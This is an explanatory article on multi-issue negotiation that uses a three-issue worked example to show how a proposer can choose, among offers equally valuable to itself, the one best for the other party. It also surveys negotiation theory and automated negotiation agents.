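# Win-win outcomes in multi-issue negotiation: Pareto efficiency and the choice among offers of equal value to one party

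## Offers that are equal for one party and different for the other

Multi-issue negotiation is bargaining in which the parties settle several issues in a single agreement, as when an employer and a recruit agree on salary, start date and holiday together. The parties rarely give these issues the same relative importance, so some agreements leave both sides better off than others do. An agreement is Pareto-efficient when no change to it would help one party without hurting the other. Much research on negotiation asks how parties reach such agreements and why they often miss them. Part of the answer is that several packages can be worth the same to the party proposing them but very different amounts to the party receiving them, and the proposer can easily overlook the choice among them.

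Suppose two parties, A and B, have three issues to settle. Each issue can end at 0, 0.5 or 1, and the number is A's share: at 1 A gets all it wants on that issue, at 0 B does, and at 0.5 they split the difference. Three issues with three values each make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible offers. Write an offer as (x1, x2, x3). Its worth to each party is

A's utility = 50x1 + 30x2 + 20x3

B's utility = 20(1 − x1) + 30(1 − x2) + 50(1 − x3)

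and if they fail to agree, both get 0. A cares most about issue 1, B cares most about issue 3, and issue 2 counts for 30 with both of them.

Now let A decide that it wants a utility of 50. Three of the 27 offers give it exactly that.

| Offer | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 80 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 50 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 50 | 20 |

A is indifferent among these offers, but the best is worth four times as much to B as the worst. A concession, by contrast, is an offer that lowers the proposer's own utility. If A proposed (0, 1, 1) and then gave up half of issue 3, A's utility would fall from 50 to 40 and B's would rise from 20 to 45. If A switched to (1, 0, 0) instead, its utility would stay at 50 and B's would rise to 80.

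*Using Similarity Criteria to Make Negotiation Trade-Offs*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, presents a method for software agents to choose among offers that are equally good for them. The agents bargain over the price, timing and quality of a service and the penalty for breaking the contract. An agent that does not want to lower its demands collects the offers that match its current target level (called an iso-curve in the paper) and looks for the one its opponent would like best, which also yields the largest joint gain, the sum of the two utilities. This is difficult because the agent does not know its opponent's utility function. An agent has reason to try when it cares about the other side's result as well as its own, as in business and telecommunications applications the researchers had encountered, where some agents belonged to the same organisation or network operator.

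### Issues, utilities and efficient agreements

*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) defines an issue, in fairly standard terms, as a matter to agree on together with its possible values, and an offer as a choice of one value for every issue. A party's utility function gives each offer a number, and the party prefers offers with higher numbers. The party is indifferent between offers with the same number, and these are its tied offers.

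In the example, both utility functions are additive. Each party scores every issue separately, multiplies each score by a weight for the issue's importance, and adds the results. A's weights are 50, 30 and 20. Most papers make the weights sum to 1, but here they sum to 100 to avoid decimals. Additivity assumes that A gains the same amount from early delivery at any price, so it cannot represent a buyer who wants the goods early only if they are cheap. Vente and colleagues note that simplifications like this make computation easier but almost always reduce expressiveness.

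A party's reservation value is the utility it gets with no agreement, and therefore the least it should accept. Here it is 0 for both parties. If B instead had a rival offer worth 30, it should refuse (0, 1, 1), which is worth only 20 to it, but accept either of the other two offers in the table. A could therefore lose the deal by choosing carelessly among offers it values equally.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and neither worse off. Going from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0) is one, because B gains 60 and A's payoff stays the same. Going from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 0) is another, because both parties gain 15. An agreement is Pareto-efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The efficient agreements form the Pareto frontier, which contains seven of the 27 offers.

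| Efficient offer | A's utility | B's utility | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 90 | 25 | 115 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 65 | 65 | 130 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 25 | 90 | 115 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Moving down the table, A concedes all of issue 3, then issue 2, then issue 1, starting with the issue that matters least to A compared with how much it matters to B. The table does not include the offer that splits every issue evenly.

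Economists also call an agreement weakly efficient if no alternative makes both parties strictly better off. The ordinary, strict notion also requires that no alternative makes one party better off and leaves the other equally well off. Across all 27 offers the two notions give the same result, because each of the 20 inefficient offers has an alternative that both parties strictly prefer. But they differ if A will discuss only the three offers worth 50 to it. None of these makes A better off than the others, so all three are weakly efficient, including the one that leaves B with 20. Only (1, 0, 0) is strictly efficient. The weak notion is therefore useless for choosing among tied offers, because they all satisfy it.

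### Why different weights create the choice

When the parties negotiate a single issue and their interests are opposed, A cannot choose among offers of equal value to A, because there is only one offer at each value. Suppose A's share is x, A's utility is 100x and B's is 100(1 − x). If A insists on 50, then x must be 0.5 and B gets 50. Every value of x is efficient, because any gain for A is a loss for B. This assumes that A strictly prefers a larger share. A buyer who does not mind whether goods arrive on Monday or Tuesday values the two offers equally, even if the delivery day is the only issue, and the seller may well prefer one of them.

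Adding issues produces ties, but ties alone do not make joint gains possible. If B has the same weights as A (50, 30 and 20) and nothing else changes, the three offers are still worth 50 to A, but each is now also worth 50 to B. B's utility is 100 minus A's for every package, so the parties are again dividing a fixed amount.

What opens the gap is a difference in weights, and a little algebra gives its size. Suppose for this purpose that shares can take any value between 0 and 1. Write a and b for A's and B's weights. Let A take an extra share d on issue i and give back just enough on issue j to stay level, which means giving back d × a_i / a_j. B loses d × b_i on the first issue and gains d × (a_i / a_j) × b_j on the second. B's net change is

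d × a_i × (b_j / a_j − b_i / a_i)

This is zero when the two ratios of weights are equal. Otherwise, one direction of the swap helps B and the other hurts it, while A's utility stays the same. In the example, if A takes 0.4 more of issue 1 and gives up all of issue 3, A gains 20 on issue 1 and loses 20 on issue 3, while B loses 8 on issue 1 and gains 50 on issue 3. Negotiators call this exchange logrolling, or a trade-off across issues.

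Faratin and colleagues name differing weights and differently shaped scoring functions as two key sources of joint improvement. A difference in shape can allow joint improvement even when all the weights are equal. For example, there might be two issues, each with a weight of 50 for both parties. A's satisfaction rises steadily with its share of an issue, while B gets 90% of its full score from half an issue. A is indifferent between splitting both issues evenly and winning one while conceding the other, but B scores 90 under the first arrangement and 50 under the second. Splitting the difference can therefore be a very good choice, depending on the parties' preferences.

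### Where the idea comes from

The idea that differences between people can be useful is older than this notation. In *Constructive Conflict*, a talk given at a conference on personnel administration in January 1925, the American management writer Mary Parker Follett described three main ways to deal with conflict (Follett, 1925). In domination one side wins, in compromise each side gives up a little for the sake of peace, and in integration they find a solution in which both desires have a place and neither side sacrifices anything. Follett gave the example of a small room in the Harvard Library where someone wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the empty room next door, which satisfied both of them because the other reader only wanted more air and she only wanted to keep the north wind off herself.

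Integration in this sense requires more than choosing well among tied offers. The window dispute had one issue with two values, open or shut, so somebody had to lose. Follett's solution added a new offer, whereas A in the three-issue example picks from a complete list. At (1, 0.5, 0) both parties do well, but A has still given up all of issue 3 and B all of issue 1, and Follett might have called that a compromise. She distrusted compromise because people who give up part of what they want will try to get the rest later. She also thought that ordinary bargaining hides the information that integration needs. In one Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and two of their representatives demanded $22.40, so the employers did not learn what the women really thought they should have.

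Business schools often teach a folk tale that is closer to the three-issue example. In the version in Ivey Business Journal's *Why Negotiation Is the Most Popular Business School Course*, two sisters quarrel over an orange and cut it in half, then one uses only the juice and the other only the rind. They treated the orange as one issue on which their interests were opposed, but the juice and the rind are separate issues, and each sister puts all her weight on a different one. Giving one sister all the juice and the other all the rind would have doubled what each could use.

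Researchers still use two terms from labour relations. *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (McKersie and Walton, 1991; first published in 1965) separates distributive bargaining, in which the parties compete over limited resources, from integrative bargaining, in which they increase their joint gain. Both can occur in the same negotiation. In the three-issue example, moving from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 0) is integrative because both parties gain 15. Moving from there to (1, 1, 0) is distributive, since A gains 15 and B loses 15.

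Roger Fisher and William Ury's *Getting to Yes* (1981) brought the integrative idea to a mass readership. It advised negotiators to look for the interests behind people's stated positions, and it introduced the term "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA, for the fallback that sets a party's reservation value. The book also retold the library story about a quarrel over a window. Kluwer Mediation Blog's *To Mary Parker Follett an apology from a fan* (2021) says that Follett deserves credit for far more than that story.

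The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, whose *The Art and Science of Negotiation* appeared in 1982, contributed most to the analytical side. In *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, he argued that negotiations often end in jointly inefficient outcomes, and that analysts could help both sides find the benefits they had missed while recognizing that they still compete. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Analysis*, a later book by Raiffa starts with parties who exchange information fully and truthfully, then gradually relaxes that assumption. In a supplement to that book, Raiffa sums up the message by saying that differences beget joint gains.

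Economists took longer to include this in formal bargaining theory. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) adds a collaborative stage before the standard bargaining model. The parties first express their priorities and jointly gather information that could enlarge the surplus, then bargain over it. The two stages affect each other in complicated ways, so a theorist cannot solve the bargaining stage on its own and add the collaborative stage afterwards.

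### What "win-win" can mean

As these ideas spread, "win-win" became their everyday name. People now use it for at least three different claims about an agreement: that both parties do better than they would with no deal, that no change would make both better off, and that both feel they have won.

An offer can easily be better than no deal for both parties without being efficient. In the three-issue example, 25 of the 27 offers meet this standard, all except the two that give one party everything, but only five of those 25 are efficient. The offer (0, 1, 1) gives both parties more than the 0 they would otherwise get, yet B could have had 60 more units of utility without A losing any. Raiffa's account of how twelve countries founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a Cold War research institute, describes a success by the standard of beating no deal. Each country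 judged the charter better than no agreement, it took a modest amount of logrolling to get there, and no representative was completely happy with it, but these facts don't show whether a better charter was available.

The negotiation researcher Leigh Thompson wants to reserve the term "win-win" for efficient agreements. Thompson's *The Truth About Win-Win Negotiating* lists the usual misreadings (any agreement at all, parties still on speaking terms, an even split) and defines a win-win as an agreement that the parties cannot mutually improve upon. If "mutually" means that both must gain, this definition describes only weak efficiency. An A who will accept only its three tied offers could then call (0, 1, 1) a win-win, because A gains nothing by switching to another of the three.

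Ivey Business Journal arranges success in a pyramid of three levels: better than the alternatives, better for both parties than a simple compromise, and Pareto-optimal. It reserves "win-win" for the middle level and describes the top as the best win-win outcome possible. But a Pareto-optimal offer can be worse for one party than the compromise. If the compromise is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then (1, 1, 0.5) is Pareto-optimal but leaves B with 25, half of what the compromise gives it. An offer can also be better for both parties than the compromise and still be inefficient. For example, (1, 0, 0.5) gives them 60 and 55, but (1, 0.5, 0) gives each of them 65. There are also seven Pareto-optimal outcomes rather than a single best one, and the parties disagree about how to rank them.

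An efficient deal can be very unequal. Even (1, 1, 1), where A takes everything, is efficient, because any change would leave A worse off. Moving from (1, 1, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 0) takes A from 90 to 65 and B from 25 to 65. Many people would call that an improvement, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because A loses. Someone who prefers the equal deal needs a standard of fairness in addition to efficiency. An equal deal can also be inefficient. Under (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), each party gets 50, which is 15 less than under (1, 0.5, 0).

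A negotiator's satisfaction with a deal may not match how good the deal is. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) asked students, members of the public and practising negotiators what they had valued in their own negotiations. Negotiation theorists sorted the 20 resulting categories into four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. Only the first group concerns the terms of the deal. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who set or focused on higher aspirations got better deals but were less happy with them. They also point out that outside a classroom, negotiators hardly ever learn the best deal the other side would have accepted. A party that agreed to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would see an even split and have no way of knowing that 65 each was possible. That may be why, as Ivey Business Journal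 reports, upwards of 20% of negotiators reach deals that leave both sides worse off than they could have been, usually without noticing.

How negotiators feel after one deal can still affect later ones. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who felt better after the first round did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for the first round's economic results. Those feelings also predicted who wanted to face the same counterpart again, which the economic results did not. Satisfaction therefore matters, though it is poor evidence that the parties found an efficient deal.

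### Comparing utilities and adding them

Testing whether an offer is efficient doesn't require comparing A's utility with B's. To test for a Pareto improvement, one asks whether A prefers the new offer to the old or is indifferent, and then asks the same about B. Each answer depends only on that party's own utilities. Vente and colleagues observe that an agent makes the same decisions after its utility function is multiplied by ten. Multiplying B's utilities by ten raises its values for A's three tied offers to 800, 500 and 200, but B still ranks them in the same order, and the same seven offers make up the frontier.

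Joint gain does not survive the change. On the original scales three efficient offers share the highest sum, 130. With B's numbers multiplied by ten, the highest sum is 1,000, at (0, 0, 0), where B takes everything and A gets nothing. Neither party's wishes have changed at all. The sum means something only if there is a reason to treat a unit of A's utility as equal to a unit of B's. Two departments of one firm that both count utility in profit have such a reason. Researchers who score each party from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 as here, have adopted a convention, and the joint gains they report depend on it. (Multiplying the two utilities together instead of adding them avoids this particular trouble, since a change of scale then multiplies every offer's score by the same amount.)

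This problem largely disappears among tied offers. A's part of the sum is 50 for all three, so the offer with the highest sum is the one B likes best, (1, 0, 0). Multiplying B's utilities by a positive number can change the size of the gain but not which offer has the highest sum, so A needs to know only how B ranks the three offers to choose among them.

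## Scoring offers and listing those that tie

In the three-issue example, A could read its tied offers off a table because its weights were given and there were only 27 offers. A real negotiator has to work out the scores, decide what score to demand, and then find the offers that reach it. An error in the scores affects both later steps.

### Turning preferences into scores

The usual scoring method is Raiffa's, which Faratin, Sierra and Jennings adapted in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* for software agents that buy and sell services. On each issue, a party scores its worst option 0, its best option 1 and the others in between. A buyer who only needs goods by the end of the month might give immediate delivery 1, delivery in the third week 0.9 and delivery next month 0. The party then combines these scores using its weights, as A and B do. Work on language models keeps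 this scheme. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), each negotiator has a private score for every option and a private reservation value.

Weights are harder to get right than the scores within an issue. One approach is to ask people for them directly. In *KODIS* (2025), a collection of disputes between buyers and sellers, participants divided 100 points among four issues, such as a refund and a formal apology. This works well enough when each issue is all-or-nothing, but when an issue has a range of options, its weight depends on the range. A buyer may say that price matters most, but if all the prices under discussion are within £10 of each other, price should have a small weight.

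Asking A about swaps gives weights that account for the range of possible outcomes on each issue. Suppose A can have either all of issue 2 or some share of issue 1, and nothing else. What share of issue 1 would make A indifferent between the two? If A answers 0.6, then issue 2 has 0.6 times the weight of issue 1. If A also says that all of issue 3 is worth 0.4 of issue 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.6 : 0.4, or 50, 30 and 20 when scaled to sum to 100. (This assumes that A's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share of issue 1. If it doesn't, the score of the share replaces the share itself.) To check the weights, A can compare all of issue 1 with all of issues 2 and 3 together. A should be indifferent, so if A clearly prefers one of them, at least one earlier answer was inaccurate.

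### Setting a target and lowering it

A target level below the reservation value would produce offers that the party should itself refuse, and a target above its best possible score would produce none at all. Between the two, many programs start high and come down as the deadline approaches. In a simplified form of the rule that Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, use,

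target = R + (M − R) × (1 − t^(1/e))

where R is the reservation value, M is the best attainable utility, and t is the share of the available time that has passed. The parameter e sets the shape of the decline. For A, with R = 0 and M = 100, three values of e give these targets:

| Time used | e = 0.2 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 99.9 | 75 | 50 |
| 50% | 96.9 | 50 | 29.3 |
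| 75% | 76.3 | 25 | 13.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers call a negotiator with e below 1 "Boulware" and one with e above 1 a "conceder". In the table, the conceder reaches A's three tied offers, which each score 50, after 25% of the available time, while the Boulware negotiator reaches them after about 87%.

No value of e is best against every opponent. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) used a tuning program to choose e and the agent's other settings by training on combinations of 20 opponents and 56 scenarios. The tuned agent beat the runner-up in a tournament by 5.1%. Other agents have no fixed schedule. *Automated Bilateral Bargaining about Multiple Attributes in a One-to-Many Setting* (Gerding, Somefun and La Poutré) studied a seller who bargains with many buyers at once. In one strategy, the seller sets its target to the value of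 the best offer any buyer has recently made, then builds packages at that level for all the buyers. Gerding and colleagues call the resulting deals fair because the seller is indifferent among those it makes at about the same time, even if the buyers get different packages.

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes MiCRO, a strategy that uses no numerical target. The agent sorts every offer from best to worst for itself. It proposes the next one on the list only if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has, and otherwise repeats an old one. The agent needs only a ranking, not exact scores, and it came second of 15 in a 2023 competition. But it orders tied offers arbitrarily. A's three offers worth 50 would be numbers 13, 14 and 15 on the list in any order, so A might propose (0, 1, 1), the worst of the three for B,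 and never get to (1, 0, 0) if B accepted.

### Finding the offers at the target

With few offers, a program can score them all, sort them and list those at the target. The number of offers is the number of options for each issue multiplied together, so this soon becomes impossible as issues are added. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) uses a test case with ten issues and ten options each, which gives ten billion offers. Koca, Baarslag and Jonker (2022), in *Enabling Negotiating Agents to Explore Very Large Outcome Spaces*, imagine a buyer and a supplier scheduling 100 shipments, each on any day of the year. This gives 365^100 offers, or about 10^256.

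Their search method, BIDS, uses the fact that scores are additive. Suppose the target is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one option for the last shipment contributes 0.02. The other 99 shipments must then contribute about 0.68. The program can therefore solve the problem for 100 issues by trying each option for the last one and using the solutions for 99, and so on down to one. With exact remainders, this would take far too long, because almost every remainder is different and needs its own solution. BIDS rounds the remainders to p decimal places so that many of them repeat, and stores the solution for each in a table. Rounding adds an error of at most 10^−p per issue. With 100 issues and five decimal places, the offer misses the target by at most 0.001, and the table has about ten million entries.

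On a laptop, with two minutes per negotiation, an agent using BIDS could handle 250 issues with ten options each. The best entrant in the 2021 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual tournament for such programs, handled 25, and entrants that listed every offer handled no more than ten. By default, NegMAS, a software platform for automated negotiation, now lists and sorts up to a million offers exactly and uses BIDS for larger domains with additive scores. At NegMAS's default precision of three decimals, however, the error for 100 issues is only guaranteed to stay within 0.1, a tenth of the whole scale.

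BIDS returns one offer per search, and the shipping example has too many ties to list. Sorting the offers into 100,000 narrow utility levels would still leave more than 10^251 in an average level. A program can only take a sample, for instance by searching for many slightly different targets and keeping one offer for each. Koca and colleagues then pick the sampled offer that scores best on a second criterion, such as the opponent's estimated utility, but cannot guarantee that it is the best available.

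The sample also has to be varied. An older method, attribute planning, gives each issue its own target and picks the nearest option. In the version that NegMAS includes, A's target of 50 out of 100 would become 0.5 on every issue. The search would return (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), worth 50 to B, and never find (1, 0, 0), worth 80 to B. Koca and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a television buyer concedes on price and quality together. The buyer's offers go from high quality at a low price, through medium quality at a medium price, to low quality at a high price. The buyer never offers high quality at a high price, although the buyer would prefer it to the last offer and the seller, who cares only about price, would accept it.

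When issues are continuous, so that A's shares can take any value, many offers tie exactly. The offers worth 50 to A are all the points where 50x1 + 30x2 + 20x3 = 50, which form a flat surface inside the cube of possible offers. With two issues they would form a line, or a curve if satisfaction did not rise in proportion to the share. To find a point on the surface, A can set its shares of all the issues but one and solve for the last. For example, if x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.5, then x3 must be 0.25.

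Money is often the natural issue to leave until last. In the job negotiations of *PieArena* (2026), a set of tests for language models, salary and bonuses are continuous, while start date, location and benefits have fixed options. A candidate could calculate, for each combination of fixed terms, the salary that brings the package to the target. Every combination whose required salary is within the permitted range then gives an exact tie. Dividing the salary range into ten levels, as NegMAS does by default with continuous issues, loses most of these ties.

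### How wide a band to accept

When all the issues have fixed options, exact ties are mostly luck. A has three offers worth 50 because its weights are round numbers. With weights of 52, 29 and 19, the same offers would be worth 52, 50 and 48, and a search for exact ties would find only one. So programs accept any offer within a band of width ε. Koca and colleagues surveyed the agents entered in ANAC from 2010 to 2021 and found that half sampled offers from a utility interval. Another 20% looked for the offer closest to a target, and 17% set a minimum for their own utility and optimised something else above it.

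If the band extends below the target, the proposer may choose an offer worth up to ε less than it had decided to demand, which is a concession even if the program doesn't label it as one. A band above the target avoids this risk. With A's original weights and a target of 60, two offers are worth exactly 60 to A, and the better one for B, (1, 0, 0.5), gives B 55. If A also considers offers up to 65, it finds (1, 0.5, 0), which is worth 65 to each of them, so both gain. If A instead considers offers down to 50, it finds (1, 0, 0), which gives B 80 but leaves A 10 short of its target.

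A proposer who allows a band below the target should keep it narrower than one round's planned concession. If A's target falls by 5 a round, a band of 10 lets A concede two rounds' worth at once. The proposer should also measure the band from the target, not from its last offer. Otherwise, with ε = 2, ten successive "equal" replacements could take A from 60 to 40.

The band must also be wide enough to cover error in the scores. Computers store most decimals approximately, so two sums that should be equal can differ in the last digit. NegMAS's *PresortingInverseUtilityFunction*, the component that lists and sorts offers, has a default absolute tolerance of 10^−12 and a default relative tolerance of 10^−6. Error in the weights is usually much larger. If each of A's three weights could be off by up to 2 points while their sum stays at 100, two offers with the same score could differ in true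 value by 4 points, so there is little reason to treat a 1-point difference in score as meaningful.

Between these limits, ε should be large enough to leave some choice. A's 27 offers are spread over 100 points, so a band 5 points wide contains between one and two offers on average. In a domain with a million offers, a band 0.1 points wide would contain about a thousand, so a negotiator could use a much smaller ε.

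### Two ways the scores can mislead

Suppose A mixes up its first two weights and uses 30, 50 and 20 instead of 50, 30 and 20. Three offers now appear to be worth 50.

| Offer | A's score with the wrong weights | A's true utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 50 | 70 | 30 |

A wants to please B without giving up any value, so it proposes (0, 1, 0) and loses 20. B also loses, because (1, 0, 0), which really is worth 50 to A, would have given B 80 instead of 70. The outcome is even worse if the parties' true weights are the same. Their interests are then directly opposed, so among any offers that A wrongly scores as equal, the one B likes best is always the worst for A. A negotiator who is unsure of its own weights should therefore be wary when a move that seems to lose it nothing makes the other side much happier.

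*Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) traces errors in weights to contaminated information and to people whose preferences do not fit the axioms of expected utility theory. It treats the inconsistencies as small measurement errors to correct. This is reasonable for errors of a few points, but it does not help when the form of the score is wrong.

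Adding separate scores for each issue gives the wrong total when issues interact. Suppose a recruit values a pay rise at 50, a company car at 30, and a parking space at 20 with the car but 0 without it. The car and space together are worth 50, the same as the rise. But if the recruit scores each item separately, the space gets 0 and the pair gets 30, so a search for packages worth 50 misses the pair. If the rise costs the employer 40 and the pair costs 15, the recruit will ask for the rise and the employer will pay 25 more than necessary. Scoring the space at 20 in every package doesn't solve the problem, because a rise and a space without the car would then score 70 when they are worth 50.

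The lecture slides *MAUT Ordinal regression 2018* (2018) define the independence condition that an additive score needs. If two packages differ on some issues and are the same on the rest, changing the shared part must not change which package the person prefers. The parking space fails this test because the recruit wants it only when both packages include the car.

When only a few issues interact, the simplest solution is to merge them. "Car and parking" becomes one issue with four options, each with its own score, and the total is additive again. Merging many issues creates too many options again. Gerding and colleagues instead multiply the scores of two interdependent issues, while *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) maps which issues depend on which. For large domains with no convenient structure, NegMAS samples offers, and the agents in *Evolutionary-aided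 negotiation model for bilateral bargaining in Ambient Intelligence domains* (2016) sample their own good offers before the negotiation starts. Sampling works with any kind of score but misses most ties, because a million draws from ten billion offers cover at most one in ten thousand.

### Agents that are unsure what their user wants

A program that negotiates for someone needs that person's scores, but few people will sit through a long interview to provide them. Tsimpoukis and colleagues ask the user only to rank some complete offers. Their program has one unknown for each option of each issue, which is the amount that option adds to an offer's total. If the user ranks offer P above offer Q, then P's amounts must add up to at least as much as Q's. The program also needs the user's favourite offer, whose total it fixes at 1. Otherwise, setting all the amounts to 0 would satisfy every inequality.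 Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, then finds the amounts that violate the inequalities least. If some violation remains, no additive score fits the ranking. Tsimpoukis and colleagues take this as evidence that the user misjudged something, although interacting issues could have the same effect.

In a simulated energy-trading domain with 7,203 offers, about 50 ranked offers were enough to recover the user's ordering almost perfectly. This helps less in finding ties, because a ranking gives the order of the offers but not the distances between them. The inequalities also allow equality, so the program may give the same score to two offers that the user ranked one above the other. Requiring a small gap between them would prevent that. Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, also start from a partial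 ranking, but search for the weights and option scores whose ranking correlates best with it. Their measure of fit also depends only on order, so the distances remain uncertain.

An agent can also ask further questions, though this bothers the user. Magra, Spreij and colleagues (2021) choose the sequence of questions that most narrows the set of utility functions the user might have. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, argue that an answer is valuable only if it could change what the agent proposes. In their example, an agent trading energy for a user called Alice has two possible offers. Suppose the first is worth 0.7 to Alice, and the second is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The second averages 0.75, so the agent would propose it first. It could ask Alice whether the second offer is worth more than 0.75. If she says no,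 its average drops to 0.625 and the agent should start with the first offer. When each offer has an even chance of acceptance, asking raises Alice's expected utility by about 0.009. If the first offer were worth 0.6, the question would be worth nothing, because neither answer would change the order.

In simulations, their agent did better at every question cost than agents that asked the questions most informative about the user. It also did better than an agent that asked nothing, as long as a question cost less than 6% of the maximum utility. By the same reasoning, an agent does not need to find out whether two offers are exactly tied if it would propose the same one either way.

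More recently, researchers have used language models to learn preferences from ordinary conversation. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model that takes no part in the bargaining talks briefly with each side and infers its interests. When preferences come from conversation, it is especially easy to mistake a wish for a requirement and score offers wrongly. The instructions for simulated users in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) forbid them to turn a soft target into a strict limit unless their private information marks it as binding. If an agent heard that A would like half of issue 2 and treated this as a minimum, it would remove (1, 0, 0) from A's tied offers, and the most B could get from those remaining would fall from 80 to 50.

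## Choosing among tied offers when the other side's preferences are known

Suppose that A has scored its own offers correctly and also knows B's weights. Two departments of one firm might know this much about each other, and so might a mediator in whom both parties have confided, although strangers often have reasons to keep their weights private. A's problem is then to choose the shares x1, x2 and x3 that

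maximise 20(1 − x1) + 30(1 − x2) + 50(1 − x3)

subject to 50x1 + 30x2 + 20x3 ≥ T

where T is A's target level. The first line is B's utility, and the second requires A's own utility to be at least T. With only 27 offers, A can cross out every offer worth less than T to it and pick B's favourite among the rest. If the issues are divisible, so that shares can take any value between 0 and 1, A can find the answer without a list.

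### The ratio rule

Suppose B starts with everything and A takes shares until it reaches T. All of issue 1 is worth 50 to A and 20 to B, so B loses 0.4 units of utility for each unit A gains there. B's loss per unit is different on the other issues.

| Issue | A's weight | B's weight | A's weight ÷ B's weight | Cost to B of one unit for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
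| 3 | 20 | 50 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

A should first take the issues that give it the most value for each point B loses. It ranks the issues by its own weight divided by B's and keeps those with the highest ratios until it reaches its target. With a target of 50, issue 1 is enough, so A proposes (1, 0, 0) and B gets 80. With a target of 65, A needs another 15 after taking issue 1. It gets this from half of issue 2, so it proposes (1, 0.5, 0) and both parties get 65.

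No other package worth T to A is better for B. When two issues have different ratios, A can take more of the issue with the higher ratio and give up some of the other, which can help B and leave A's total unchanged. So a package cannot be the best one for B if A holds any part of one issue while B holds any part of another with a higher ratio. These swaps run out only when A has all of the issues above some cut-off ratio, none of those below it, and perhaps part of the issue at the cut-off. When all the ratios differ, only one such package gives A exactly T. The parties therefore never need to split more than one issue. If two issues have the same ratio, A can trade one for the other without changing either party's total.

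A negotiator who keeps whatever matters most to it can leave the other side much worse off than necessary. Suppose B's weights were 70, 20 and 10 instead. If A kept issue 1, its own most important issue, A would get 50 and B would get 30. But the ratio of A's weight to B's is lowest on issue 1 (50/70, or about 0.7) and higher on issues 2 and 3 (1.5 and 2). If A kept those two and gave up issue 1, it would still get 50, and B would get 70.

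The rule also works when satisfaction does not rise in proportion to the share, as long as A applies it to small steps instead of whole issues and each further step on an issue has a lower ratio than the one before. In an earlier example, both parties gave two issues equal weight, but B got 90% of its full score on an issue from half of it. Taking half of either issue adds 25 to A's score and lowers B's by 5, while taking the other half as well adds another 25 to A's and lowers B's by a further 45. With a target of 50, A should therefore take half of each issue, which leaves B with 90.

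When issues interact, an issue has no single ratio, because its worth depends on the rest of the package. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* presents a method for this case. A mediator learns the parties' preferences by asking them to value or compare outcomes. The method turns the search for efficient packages into a problem of cutting a network of linked issues into parts. Unlike most methods for interdependent issues, it is guaranteed to find an efficient package. The difficulty depends even more on the pattern of links than on the number of issues. Scale-free networks, in which a few issues have most of the links, are relatively easy to cut.

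### Why the target has to be a minimum

Many search methods look for offers worth exactly the target, or as close to it as possible. A's problem, as written above, also allows offers worth more, which matters when the options are fixed. Suppose A sets a target of 30. Only one of the 27 offers, (0, 1, 0), is worth exactly 30 to A, and it gives B 70. If A considers every offer worth at least 30, the best one for B is (1, 0, 0), which gives A 50 and B 80. Both parties do better with this offer, but the exact search excludes it because it is worth more than 30 to A.

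The 27 offers give A 19 different utilities. Only seven offers are efficient, and each gives A a different utility, so 12 of the 19 levels have no efficient offer. If A targets one of those 12 levels, such as 30, and chooses B's favourite among the offers at exactly that level, it will propose an inefficient offer.

With divisible issues, insisting on exactly the target usually does no harm. If a package gave A more than it demanded, A could give B a little more of some issue, and B would gain. B's favourite package therefore gives A exactly T. For a target of 30, it is (0.6, 0, 0), which is worth 88 to B. This assumes that B wants every issue. If B did not care about issue 1, A would be giving up 40% of it without benefiting B.

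### Why the answer is efficient

That last case shows that a minimum is not quite enough either. If B's weight on issue 1 is 0 and A's target is 30, A can take any share of issue 1 from 60% upwards without affecting B. All of these packages solve A's problem, but only (1, 0, 0) is efficient. A therefore needs a second step, which is to choose the best offer for A when several are equally good for B.

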